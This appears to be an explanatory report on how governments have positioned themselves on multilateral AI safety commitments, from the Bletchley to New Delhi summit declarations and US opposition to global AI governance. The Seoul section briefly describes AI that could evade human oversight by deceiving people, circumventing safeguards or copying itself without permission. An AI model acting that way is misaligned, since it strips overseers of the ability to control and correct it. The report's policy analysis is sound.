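# National governments' positions on multilateral AI safety commitments

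## What is a multilateral AI safety commitment?

A multilateral AI safety commitment is a joint promise about conduct that three or more governments make to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence. The harm might come from misuse, system failures, or a loss of human control over AI. Most of these commitments concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build, mainly in the United States and China. Commitments can be legally binding, but outside the European Union, which makes law for its own members, nearly all commitments between governments on frontier AI rest on good faith.

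Multilateral AI safety commitments are recent. The United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and later summits in the series were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. AI also came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the United Nations' general debate in September 2026, while five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around that time, but it falls outside the definition because only two governments made it.

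### The forms a commitment takes

A treaty creates the strongest obligation. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Usually a representative signs the treaty first, and the state later ratifies it, formally consenting to be bound. Between signing and ratifying, the state must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. Once the state has ratified and the treaty is in force, it must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that does not join has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents to them, which matters for AI because two countries build most of the technology.

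The leading example for AI is the convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a Council member. On that record, the convention does not yet bind anyone. A treaty's commitments can also be weak. The convention's reliability clause requires each party to "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" the reliability of AI systems, and it is hard to imagine conduct that would plainly breach it.

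A declaration is a joint political text that its signatories are expected to honour but that creates no legal duty. Negotiators often choose the word for that reason, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). Some declarations still become binding over time, as much of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights has under customary law. An instrument's name does not determine its legal status, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. For example, a political text on frontier AI published in November 2026 has two names: the French presidency published it as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

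A declaration's verbs are a better guide than its title to what signatories have agreed to do. In the Paris Declaration, policy makers "commit" to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, but they only "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. Developers "commit" to mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training, but they only "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from a model. Signatories who "commit" promise an action that someone could later check, while those who "recognize" or "acknowledge" a subject agree that it matters without having to do anything about it. Qualifiers can also weaken a commitment. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration leaves open who judges what is appropriate.

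United Nations resolutions come from two bodies with different powers. The General Assembly can only make recommendations to governments, though it can create bodies and assign work to the UN itself. According to Minkara, its resolution of August 26, 2025 on AI established a scientific panel of 40 members that must publish a report every year. Governments do not have to act on the panel's findings. The Security Council can bind governments, because all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out its decisions, but most of its resolutions impose no duty. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *soft law* entry gives a strict reading, under which only resolutions adopted under Chapter VII of the charter, which deals with threats to peace, are binding. The entry attributes much of the weakness of resolutions to vague wording, which helps governments reach consensus, and adds that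 a precise recommendation can have an effect without legal force.

The remaining form is the voluntary pledge that companies make at a government's invitation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained promises from leading AI companies to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below limits the companies set themselves. Strictly speaking, this was not a multilateral commitment, since no government promised anything, but such pledges belong to the subject because governments use them to get companies to do things the law does not yet require. The Paris Declaration contains promises by both heads of government and chief executives. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported a French safety group's complaint that the declaration lacks means of enforcement and observed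 that it sets no shared limits on risk.

### How a government shows its position

Signing is a government's most visible signal, and which text it signs matters as much as whether it signs. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined dozens of countries in a French-led declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The UAE is not among the nine governments on the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Declaration, which dates from the same week.

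A refusal to sign is harder to interpret, because counting signatures does not show why a government declined. When dozens of countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined for nearly opposite reasons. DW (2025) reported that the American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit against excessive regulation. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British government spokesperson who objected that the statement was unclear on global governance (standing international rules or bodies with some authority over AI) and did too little on national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity that same day.

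Staying away is milder, and governments can do it partially. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend that Paris summit but sent the technology secretary instead, ThePrint reported. Governments can also attend without signing. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the November 2026 meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, but the United States did not sign it.

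Votes provide a clearer record of governments' positions. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the members of the new scientific panel and then voted against them, calling the panel an overreach of the United Nations' mandate. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the United States and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The Assembly has 193 members, as Newsday noted, so 72 neither voted nor abstained. They may have been reluctant or simply absent, and a member that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote. Abstentions also need careful interpretation, since Ukraine's representative supported the panel and objected only to an expert whom Russia had nominated.

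A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change how some of its provisions apply to that state. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one, for federal states whose constitutions divide powers between the centre and the regions, and the Dutch treaty database shows that no state has used it so far. The European Union, Norway and Ukraine have instead attached formal declarations. The convention lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, and Norway used its declaration to expand its obligations by promising to apply the convention's principles to them in full.

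Lastly, a government can offer a rival text. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the British summit, but still attended the summit and signed the declaration.

### The forums and their rules

Where governments negotiate does much to determine what they can agree. The table sets out the main forums.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | What it produces |
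|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | No fixed membership; the host invites governments, companies and researchers | No vote; each government signs or declines | Declarations and company pledges |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part | Consensus | Leaders' statements; through its Hiroshima process (2023), principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers |
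| G20 | 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union | Consensus | Leaders' declarations |
| OECD | About 40 mostly rich democracies; China is not a member | Consensus | Binding decisions and non-binding recommendations; its AI Principles (2019) are a recommendation |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; some outsiders may join its AI convention | Its Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty text, by two-thirds if need be; each state then decides whether to ratify | Treaties and recommendations |
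| APEC | 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the United States, China and Taiwan | Consensus | Non-binding statements |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states with one vote each | Simple majority; two-thirds on important questions, including peace and security | Recommendations; new UN bodies |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes, with no permanent member voting against | Recommendations and binding decisions |

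When a forum decides by consensus, any member can veto the text, so it tends to settle at whatever the most reluctant government will accept. The summits avoid this by letting willing governments sign without the others, but those that don't sign promise nothing. At the United Nations, the General Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did over the panel, but it can only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind every member, but the UN Charter requires the permanent members to concur, and these include the United States and China. Therefore, no forum in the table can impose on either country a duty that its government has not accepted.

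Governments choose among these forums to suit their aims. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants in 2027 to take international AI standards to the G20, which, unlike the G7, includes China.

### Safety, security and fairness

Speeches about AI often run three aims together. Safety, as defined above, is the prevention of severe harm from misuse, failure or loss of control. National security is the protection of a particular state, and often of its lead, against rivals and attackers. Fairness is the just treatment of different groups of people, and fairness measures are the rules or technical steps meant to secure it. An invented clause for each makes the difference easier to see. Here is one for safety:

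> Each government shall require developers to show, before they train a more capable model, that they can shut it down.

The danger here lies in the model, whoever owns it. Two rivals could both sign and both be better off, since a model that escapes control in one country may do damage in the other. A security clause has a different shape:

> Each government shall prevent the transfer of frontier models to states that threaten the signatories.

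Now the danger is another government, and the remedy is to withhold something from it. Allies can sign this together. The state it is aimed at cannot sensibly join, and the clause gives that state a reason to distrust whatever else the signatories propose. For fairness one might write:

> Each government shall require employers to check that hiring software does not reject qualified women more often than qualified men.

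The test now compares groups. It would apply to fairly simple software, far less capable than frontier AI, and the harm to any one applicant may be serious but not catastrophic. Real clauses of this type use the language of equality. For instance, the Council of Europe's convention commits its parties to measures aimed at "fair, just and equitable outcomes".

Safety and security overlap, chiefly over misuse. A terrorist group that uses a model to help design a pathogen poses a safety problem under the definition used here, but any defence ministry would call it a security problem. The Paris Declaration mentions misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same sentence as loss of control. The forum can also lead a government to switch from one term to the other. France convened the Security Council on frontier AI in September 2026 and, according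 to the Center on International Cooperation, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Council's mandate is international peace and security, so a case for discussing AI there has to be a security case, even when much of the worry is about loss of control.

Fairness overlaps less with safety, but drafters often include it in the same commitments. The February 2025 statement called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". A government that cared about "safe" and "secure" but disliked "inclusive" could not sign on to only part of the list.

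## Which governments signed the AI summit declarations, and why did some refuse?

Each of the four AI summits so far has ended with a joint declaration, and most of the larger countries have signed most of them. The United States and the United Kingdom signed at Bletchley Park (the British summit of November 2023), Seoul and New Delhi, but declined to sign in Paris in February 2025. China signed all but the Seoul declaration. Nineteen countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and the UAE, have signed all four, as has the European Union. But the texts changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that signing no longer meant the same thing.

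The table compares them. Seoul produced two texts, one by leaders and one by ministers, which share a row.

| Summit | Who signed | Severe risks | Bias, inclusion and access | What signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | "Fairness" and "bias mitigation"; help for developing countries | To identify frontier risks together, build policies at home, support safety research and meet again |
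| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; China in neither group | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | Cultural, linguistic and gender diversity; narrower digital divides | To cooperate through safety institutes and work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, at first count; the United States and Britain declined | None named | Human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, "open" and "inclusive" AI | To start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI, and keep working on transparency |
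| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia; the EU; a UN agricultural fund | None named; "potential security aspects" | Affordable access, skills, wide adoption | Almost nothing; signatories "take note" of voluntary schemes |

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned that people might deliberately misuse frontier AI models, or that developers might fail to keep the models aligned with human intentions. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said the risks arose partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the dangers hard to predict. They said it was urgent to study those risks because AI was changing fast and investment in it was accelerating.

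The signatories' commitments were much milder than their description of the risks. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and accepted that national approaches might differ. The declaration also already addressed growth and fairness. It favours "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, welcomes policies that help poorer countries build AI capacity, and lists "bias mitigation" alongside ethics and privacy among the matters needing attention. No other summit text uses the word "bias".

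At the same meeting, the American delegation announced a national AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023).

Six months later, in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU gave equal weight to safety, innovation and inclusivity, calling them "inter-related goals". They backed their safety institutes, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that they had agreed to launch an international network of these institutes. The leaders offered little detail on severe risks.

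The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), reproduced in full by "The World and Japan" Database, is more specific about danger than any other summit text. In it, the ministers of 27 countries named two capabilities that could make a model's risks severe. The first is meaningfully helping terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is the ability to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself without permission.

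The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Thresholds let governments decide which test results should worry them before a particular company's product is at stake. The ministers stated an "ambition" to have proposals to consider before the summit in France, which was a soft promise but one that outsiders could check. China did not sign the statement, so the most detailed text on severe risks lacks the signature of one of the two countries that build most frontier models.

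### What changed in Paris

The Paris statement did not include the proposals on thresholds. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content. Most of the text concerns digital divides, jobs, AI's energy use, and open models. Signatories also reaffirmed an earlier promise to start a dialogue and a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations.

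The drafters had settled nearly all of this text before the leaders met. A draft dated February 7, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs from the final version mainly in one sentence. In the draft, participants "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, but in the final version they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in the forums that deal with it.

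The Canadian list has 58 countries, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later counted 61. News reports focused on the two famous absentees, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also signed at Bletchley Park and Seoul, are missing from the Canadian list too. Some of them may be among the later additions.

### Vance's speech

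The American government did not immediately explain its refusal, Reuters reported. The nearest thing to an explanation is JD Vance's speech at the summit on February 11, 2025. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to GZERO's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he set out: keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and making AI good for workers.

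Vance compared AI with the steam engine and warned that too many rules could kill it, according to *AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). If AI is that important, a rule that slows it down does great harm, most of it invisible because it consists of things nobody gets to invent. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, admired the speech. Its article *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* interprets the speech as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach, in which governments regulate a technology before anyone has proved that it does harm.

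When Vance complained about bias, he meant that AI systems should not have a political slant. The governments at Bletchley Park had listed "bias mitigation" together with human rights and fairness, which suggests they meant unequal treatment. A government can want to remove either kind of bias, or both, so using the same word obscures a disagreement about what needs fixing.

Vance also argued that when a large incumbent asks for a safety rule, governments should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the incumbent. The suspicion is reasonable, since a big company can absorb legal costs that would put a small competitor out of business. But a rule that helps an incumbent may still be a good one, because it can also prevent a disaster.

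In a passage reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers "really miss the point". He expected AI to make people more productive and prosperous. In the same passage, he said that the United States leads in AI and plans to stay there.

Vance's speech does not fully explain why the United States refused to sign. He attacked excessive regulation, but the Paris statement would not have obliged any government to regulate anything, so his criticism fits the European Union's laws much better. The statement's references to gender equality and sustainability, its aim of "coordination in international governance", and its support for new UN bodies seem more likely to have been the obstacles. A year later, the same administration endorsed a declaration that contained none of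 these. The Paris statement also made no promise about severe risks, so the United States did not reject one by refusing to sign.

### The British refusal

According to HCAMag, Britain complained that the statement did too little on global governance and national security. The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest" and would keep working with France.

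Britain's objection about governance has some force. The statement has governments take note of discussions held elsewhere, which offers little practical guidance, though the sentence this replaced was only slightly more definite. The objection about security is weaker. A footnote in the February 7 draft limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and Britain hosted the first of those summits. Still, ministers in Seoul had discussed weapons in the hands of non-state groups within that limit, so the Paris drafters could have too.

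### Why France, China and India signed

Governments seldom explain why they sign a declaration the way they explain why they refuse, and the aims of these three in Paris are a better guide to their reasons than anything they said about signing. France and India co-chaired the summit, so the text was largely theirs. The French organisers hoped to attract investment to European AI, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025), and President Emmanuel Macron used the meeting to advertise France's nuclear electricity. The statement's attention to energy suited him. France also launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI there, with 91 partners, including ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

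China promotes open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and argues that this spreads the benefits around the world. The Paris signatories endorsed a focus on "open AI models". *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, highlighted the passages on the public interest and digital divides. The statement also reflects India's interest in access for developing countries, which became the main theme when India hosted the next summit. Both governments got language they liked without having to change their conduct.

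### New Delhi, where the United States signed

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the United States among the 87 countries that endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, as are Iran and Israel.

Counts of the New Delhi declaration's signatories vary. An Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Dawn gave 86 countries, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations. The difference is probably due to late signatories. India's government had already delayed releasing the text by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

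The declaration had broad support but little substance. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "governance", "human rights" or "inclusive", all of which appear in the Paris statement, and it does not mention the United Nations. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Signatories "take note" of a charter on spreading AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several guides to good practice. They agreed on only one point about danger, that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". AFP described the declaration as cautious about risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but neither appears in the text.

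It is unclear whether the drafters removed all this to win over Washington. A February 10 draft marked "revised", the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text, so any bargaining over the wording had largely finished more than a week before the summit. The draft does not show who asked for which omission. The result suited the United States. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit "we totally reject global governance of AI" the day before the declaration came out. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sensibly concludes that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding.

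The European Union endorsed the same document for nearly the opposite reason. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the endorsement as part of "strengthening global AI governance". Because both sides could interpret the declaration as supporting their position, it did not settle their disagreement.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration is less clear about global governance than the Paris statement was, and it addresses national security only in the vague line on security aspects. By the standards British officials applied in Paris, they should have refused again. Perhaps they had lowered their standards, or perhaps they had cared all along whether the United States was signing.

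Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American endorsement showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential". His main point was that the fourth summit had produced any commitments at all.

### Did the summits drop safety for growth?

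Brookings describes the New Delhi summit as a shift away from AI safety as the organising idea and towards adoption and development. The wording of the summit declarations supports this. Governments referred to "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley Park, and in Seoul they named specific capabilities and planned thresholds. In Paris they referred to information integrity, and in New Delhi to "security aspects". The safety language was strongest in Seoul and weakened in less than two years.

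The Paris statement was mostly about inclusion, sustainability and the public interest, so "growth" is a poor name for what replaced safety there. The word fits the New Delhi summit better. Some observers think the change was overdue. Singh (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that development and getting AI to ordinary users are legitimate aims for global cooperation and should not have to wait until governments have dealt with safety.

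Singh is right that poorer countries need not treat their own priorities as an afterthought, but later drafters could have added access without removing severe risks. The Seoul ministers covered both in one document, which has a whole section on inclusivity, with promises on education, languages and developing countries, as well as passages on weapons and loss of control.

Governments' actions at the summits changed along with the wording of the declarations. The American institute and the network of institutes date from the first two summits, as do companies' safety pledges in Seoul. The Paris summit produced the coalition on sustainable AI and plans for an observatory on AI's energy use. In New Delhi, the United States signed a separate declaration with India favouring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit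 closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a $200 billion boost for India. Companies also made new voluntary commitments there, but these concerned data on how people use AI and better performance in neglected languages, according to Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. Perrigo thought the event worked as much like a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting.

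One part of the safety agenda survived. The full scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which the Seoul ministers had looked forward to seeing before the Paris summit, came out in January 2025. Some governments have also returned to severe risks outside the summit series, including the nine that signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

A longer list of signatories does not make up for the weaker text. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at Carnegie, told Perrigo that frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries cannot force a global conversation. If Leicht is right, the American and Chinese signatures matter most. Those two governments have signed the same summit text only twice, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi. They named the danger only at Bletchley Park, where they promised mainly to study it.

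### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss want partnerships and joint approaches that outlast the meeting, and have put the physicist Fabiola Gianotti in charge of delivering them. She ran the European laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, so she has long experience of getting many governments to fund a shared project.

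Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, has said he wants the summit to address developing countries' participation and to tie rule-making more closely to science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Safety is back among the announced aims, though so far without any mention of thresholds or loss of control. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, also describes the event as a summit on AI governance. If the word "governance" returns to the declaration, the United States will have to decide whether it can sign. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

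## Why does the United States reject global governance of AI?

Since 2025 the United States has opposed giving any international body authority over AI. The Trump administration holds that AI policy belongs to national governments, and that international rules would slow American companies in a race with China. It accepts some cooperation, including talks on specific threats and agreements with chosen partners. By the autumn of 2026, most other governments and the heads of several leading American AI companies openly disagreed with this position.

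### How the position took shape

The administration set out its approach in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the plan's section on international diplomacy, in which the administration supports "likeminded nations working together" on AI. But the administration argues that too many such efforts have called for "burdensome regulations" or for vague codes of conduct promoting "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". It also says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance in other efforts.

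The complaint about China is about who writes the rules, and the obvious remedy is for Americans to take a bigger part in writing them. The State Department has described roughly that policy. A spokesperson quoted in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* said that the United States would "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, which suggests that Washington wants a particular kind of international governance.

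On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that too much regulation encourages centralisation, which stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". His list of "ideological fixations" included social equity, climate change and "so-called existential risk", meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity.

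The worry about tyranny deserves more attention than critics usually give it. A body that could enforce limits on AI everywhere would need to know what every developer was doing and be able to stop it, and a government that captured the body would gain a great deal of power. Kratsios addresses this danger, but not the risk that without international rules, power could concentrate in whichever company or country builds the strongest models.

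American diplomats repeated the policy a month later in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) calls efforts to control AI through the UN "or other global bodies" "counterproductive" and says AI governance must respect national sovereignty.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told NBC News that the Americans had misrepresented the UN's work. He said its new scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI are places to cooperate, and that regulation stays with sovereign states. Gill is right about the law, and his answer addresses the complaint about sovereignty. It doesn't address the complaint about influence, because even a non-binding recommendation can spread standards that Washington dislikes.

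*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that countries were mostly united in calling for cooperation and that only the United States pushed back. CSIS also read Kratsios's remarks as sceptical of voluntary compacts.

### The fullest explanation, in New Delhi

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) gives the most complete version of the argument. Kratsios said AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He warned that focusing on "speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. As a cautionary example, he said nuclear power could have brought abundance, but governments abandoned it for decades out of fear.

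Kratsios supported some regulation. He said that people will not trust AI without policies to safeguard the public interest, and he favoured rules for particular uses and industries, built on existing law. He also wanted Congress to pass a national framework that would protect children, prevent censorship and respect intellectual property. None of the aims he listed concerned severe harm from frontier models.

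Kratsios advised other governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this would rule out almost any agreement, since non-binding texts are arguably symbolic and binding ones give up some freedom of action. Yet the United States endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, so it seems to object to symbolic texts only when they include subjects it dislikes.

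Some of the resistance has little to do with AI. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group hostile to the administration, describes a paper in which the American mission to the UN turns away from "ideological multilateralism" and wants the organisation to answer to the countries that fund it. The group also mentions the American withdrawal from 66 international organisations. A government leaving that many bodies would probably be reluctant to create another one for AI.

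### The United Nations in September 2026

In his speech to the General Assembly on September 22, 2026, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader in the technology, according to Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, quoted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" and observed that it contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

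The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new structure of global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits.

This claim is easier to defend than the one he made in 2025. Someone who takes loss of control seriously could still believe that a pause would fail or that a global regulator would make matters worse. But they would need another way to prevent the harm, and a share in the benefits would not prevent it.

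### "Globalist" or "robust"?

On November 19, 2026, Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI, which he was by then calling "super intelligence", or SI, was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on one word of what he said next.

News reports differ on what kind of AI regulation Trump opposes. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, has "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also has "robust", and credits the White House press pool, a small group of reporters who share their notes with other outlets. Reports in other languages differ in the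 same way. Vedomosti's *Трамп на саммите АТЭС выступил против глобального регулирования ИИ* (2026), in Russian, refers to "global" regulation, while 楊 (2026), in *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」*, refers to "strict" regulation.

If Trump said "globalist", he rejected international rules but left room for domestic ones. "Robust" would mean he rejected strict rules anywhere but left room for weak ones, perhaps even international ones. "Globalist" seems more likely, because he had used the word about AI at the UN two months earlier and it sounds enough like "robust" to be misheard. Bloomberg and IANS both reported "robust", but this is weak evidence because they may have relied on the same pool report.

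In both versions, Trump ruled out strict international regulation and opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", a phrase that could also cover much domestic law.

### What the administration refuses and what it accepts

American officials have answered different proposals differently, as the table shows.

| Proposal | American answer | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| An international body with authority over AI | Refused | Kratsios at the Security Council in 2025 and in New Delhi in 2026 |
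| A pause, or a slowdown that governments coordinate | Refused | Trump and Kratsios, September 2026 |
| Shared limits on frontier AI, set by global rules | Refused | Trump at the UN and at APEC, 2026 |
| Technical standards led by industry | Accepted | An initiative on standards for AI agents, February 2026 |
| Joint work on specific threats, such as cyberattacks | Under discussion | Jacob Helberg of the State Department, June 2026 |
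| AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons | Offered | Trump at the General Assembly, September 2025 |
| Agreements with chosen partners | Preferred | The Pax Silica group and a partnership with India |

At a think-tank event in June 2026, Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov. But he saw potential benefits in coordinating on cybersecurity, risks to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes, which he described as "real-world harms". He said the administration had not yet decided how far to go.

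Trump's offer on biological weapons went further. In September 2025, he told the General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning them. The treaty has no inspectors, so a working system would fill a gap. Trump even hoped that the UN could play "a constructive role". However, the proposal would use AI to check whether states are obeying an existing treaty and would place no limits on AI itself.

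The same is true of everything in the table that the administration accepts. It will share information, technology and technical standards, but keeps the decision about what American companies may build. The incident agreement with China, which a later section examines, also involves no international body.

### Exports, partners and the G20

The administration offers American technology in place of global governance. Kratsios calls the aim "AI sovereignty", meaning that a country owns and uses the best available AI for its own people, under its own control. He told governments in New Delhi that none of them could build every part of an AI system alone, and that they should buy the best components now, mostly from American companies, while their own companies catch up. "They build it; it's yours," he said. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact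 Summit* (2026) presented this pursuit of sovereignty as the replacement for global governance.

Kratsios named two obstacles for poorer countries, money and technical skill, and announced programmes for each. A new World Bank fund and several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, would help pay for imports of American AI. A branch of the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, would supply technical help. A National Champions Initiative would let local companies integrate their products with American systems.

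The export programme has begun to produce agreements in Southeast Asia. 楊, citing the *Epoch Times*, reported cooperation with the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei, including a $37 million contract between the Philippine defence department and an American company. Deals like these may matter more to a government short of computing power than a seat in a UN discussion. They also suit American companies. By Kratsios's figures, more than three quarters of the users of their main AI platforms were already outside the United States.

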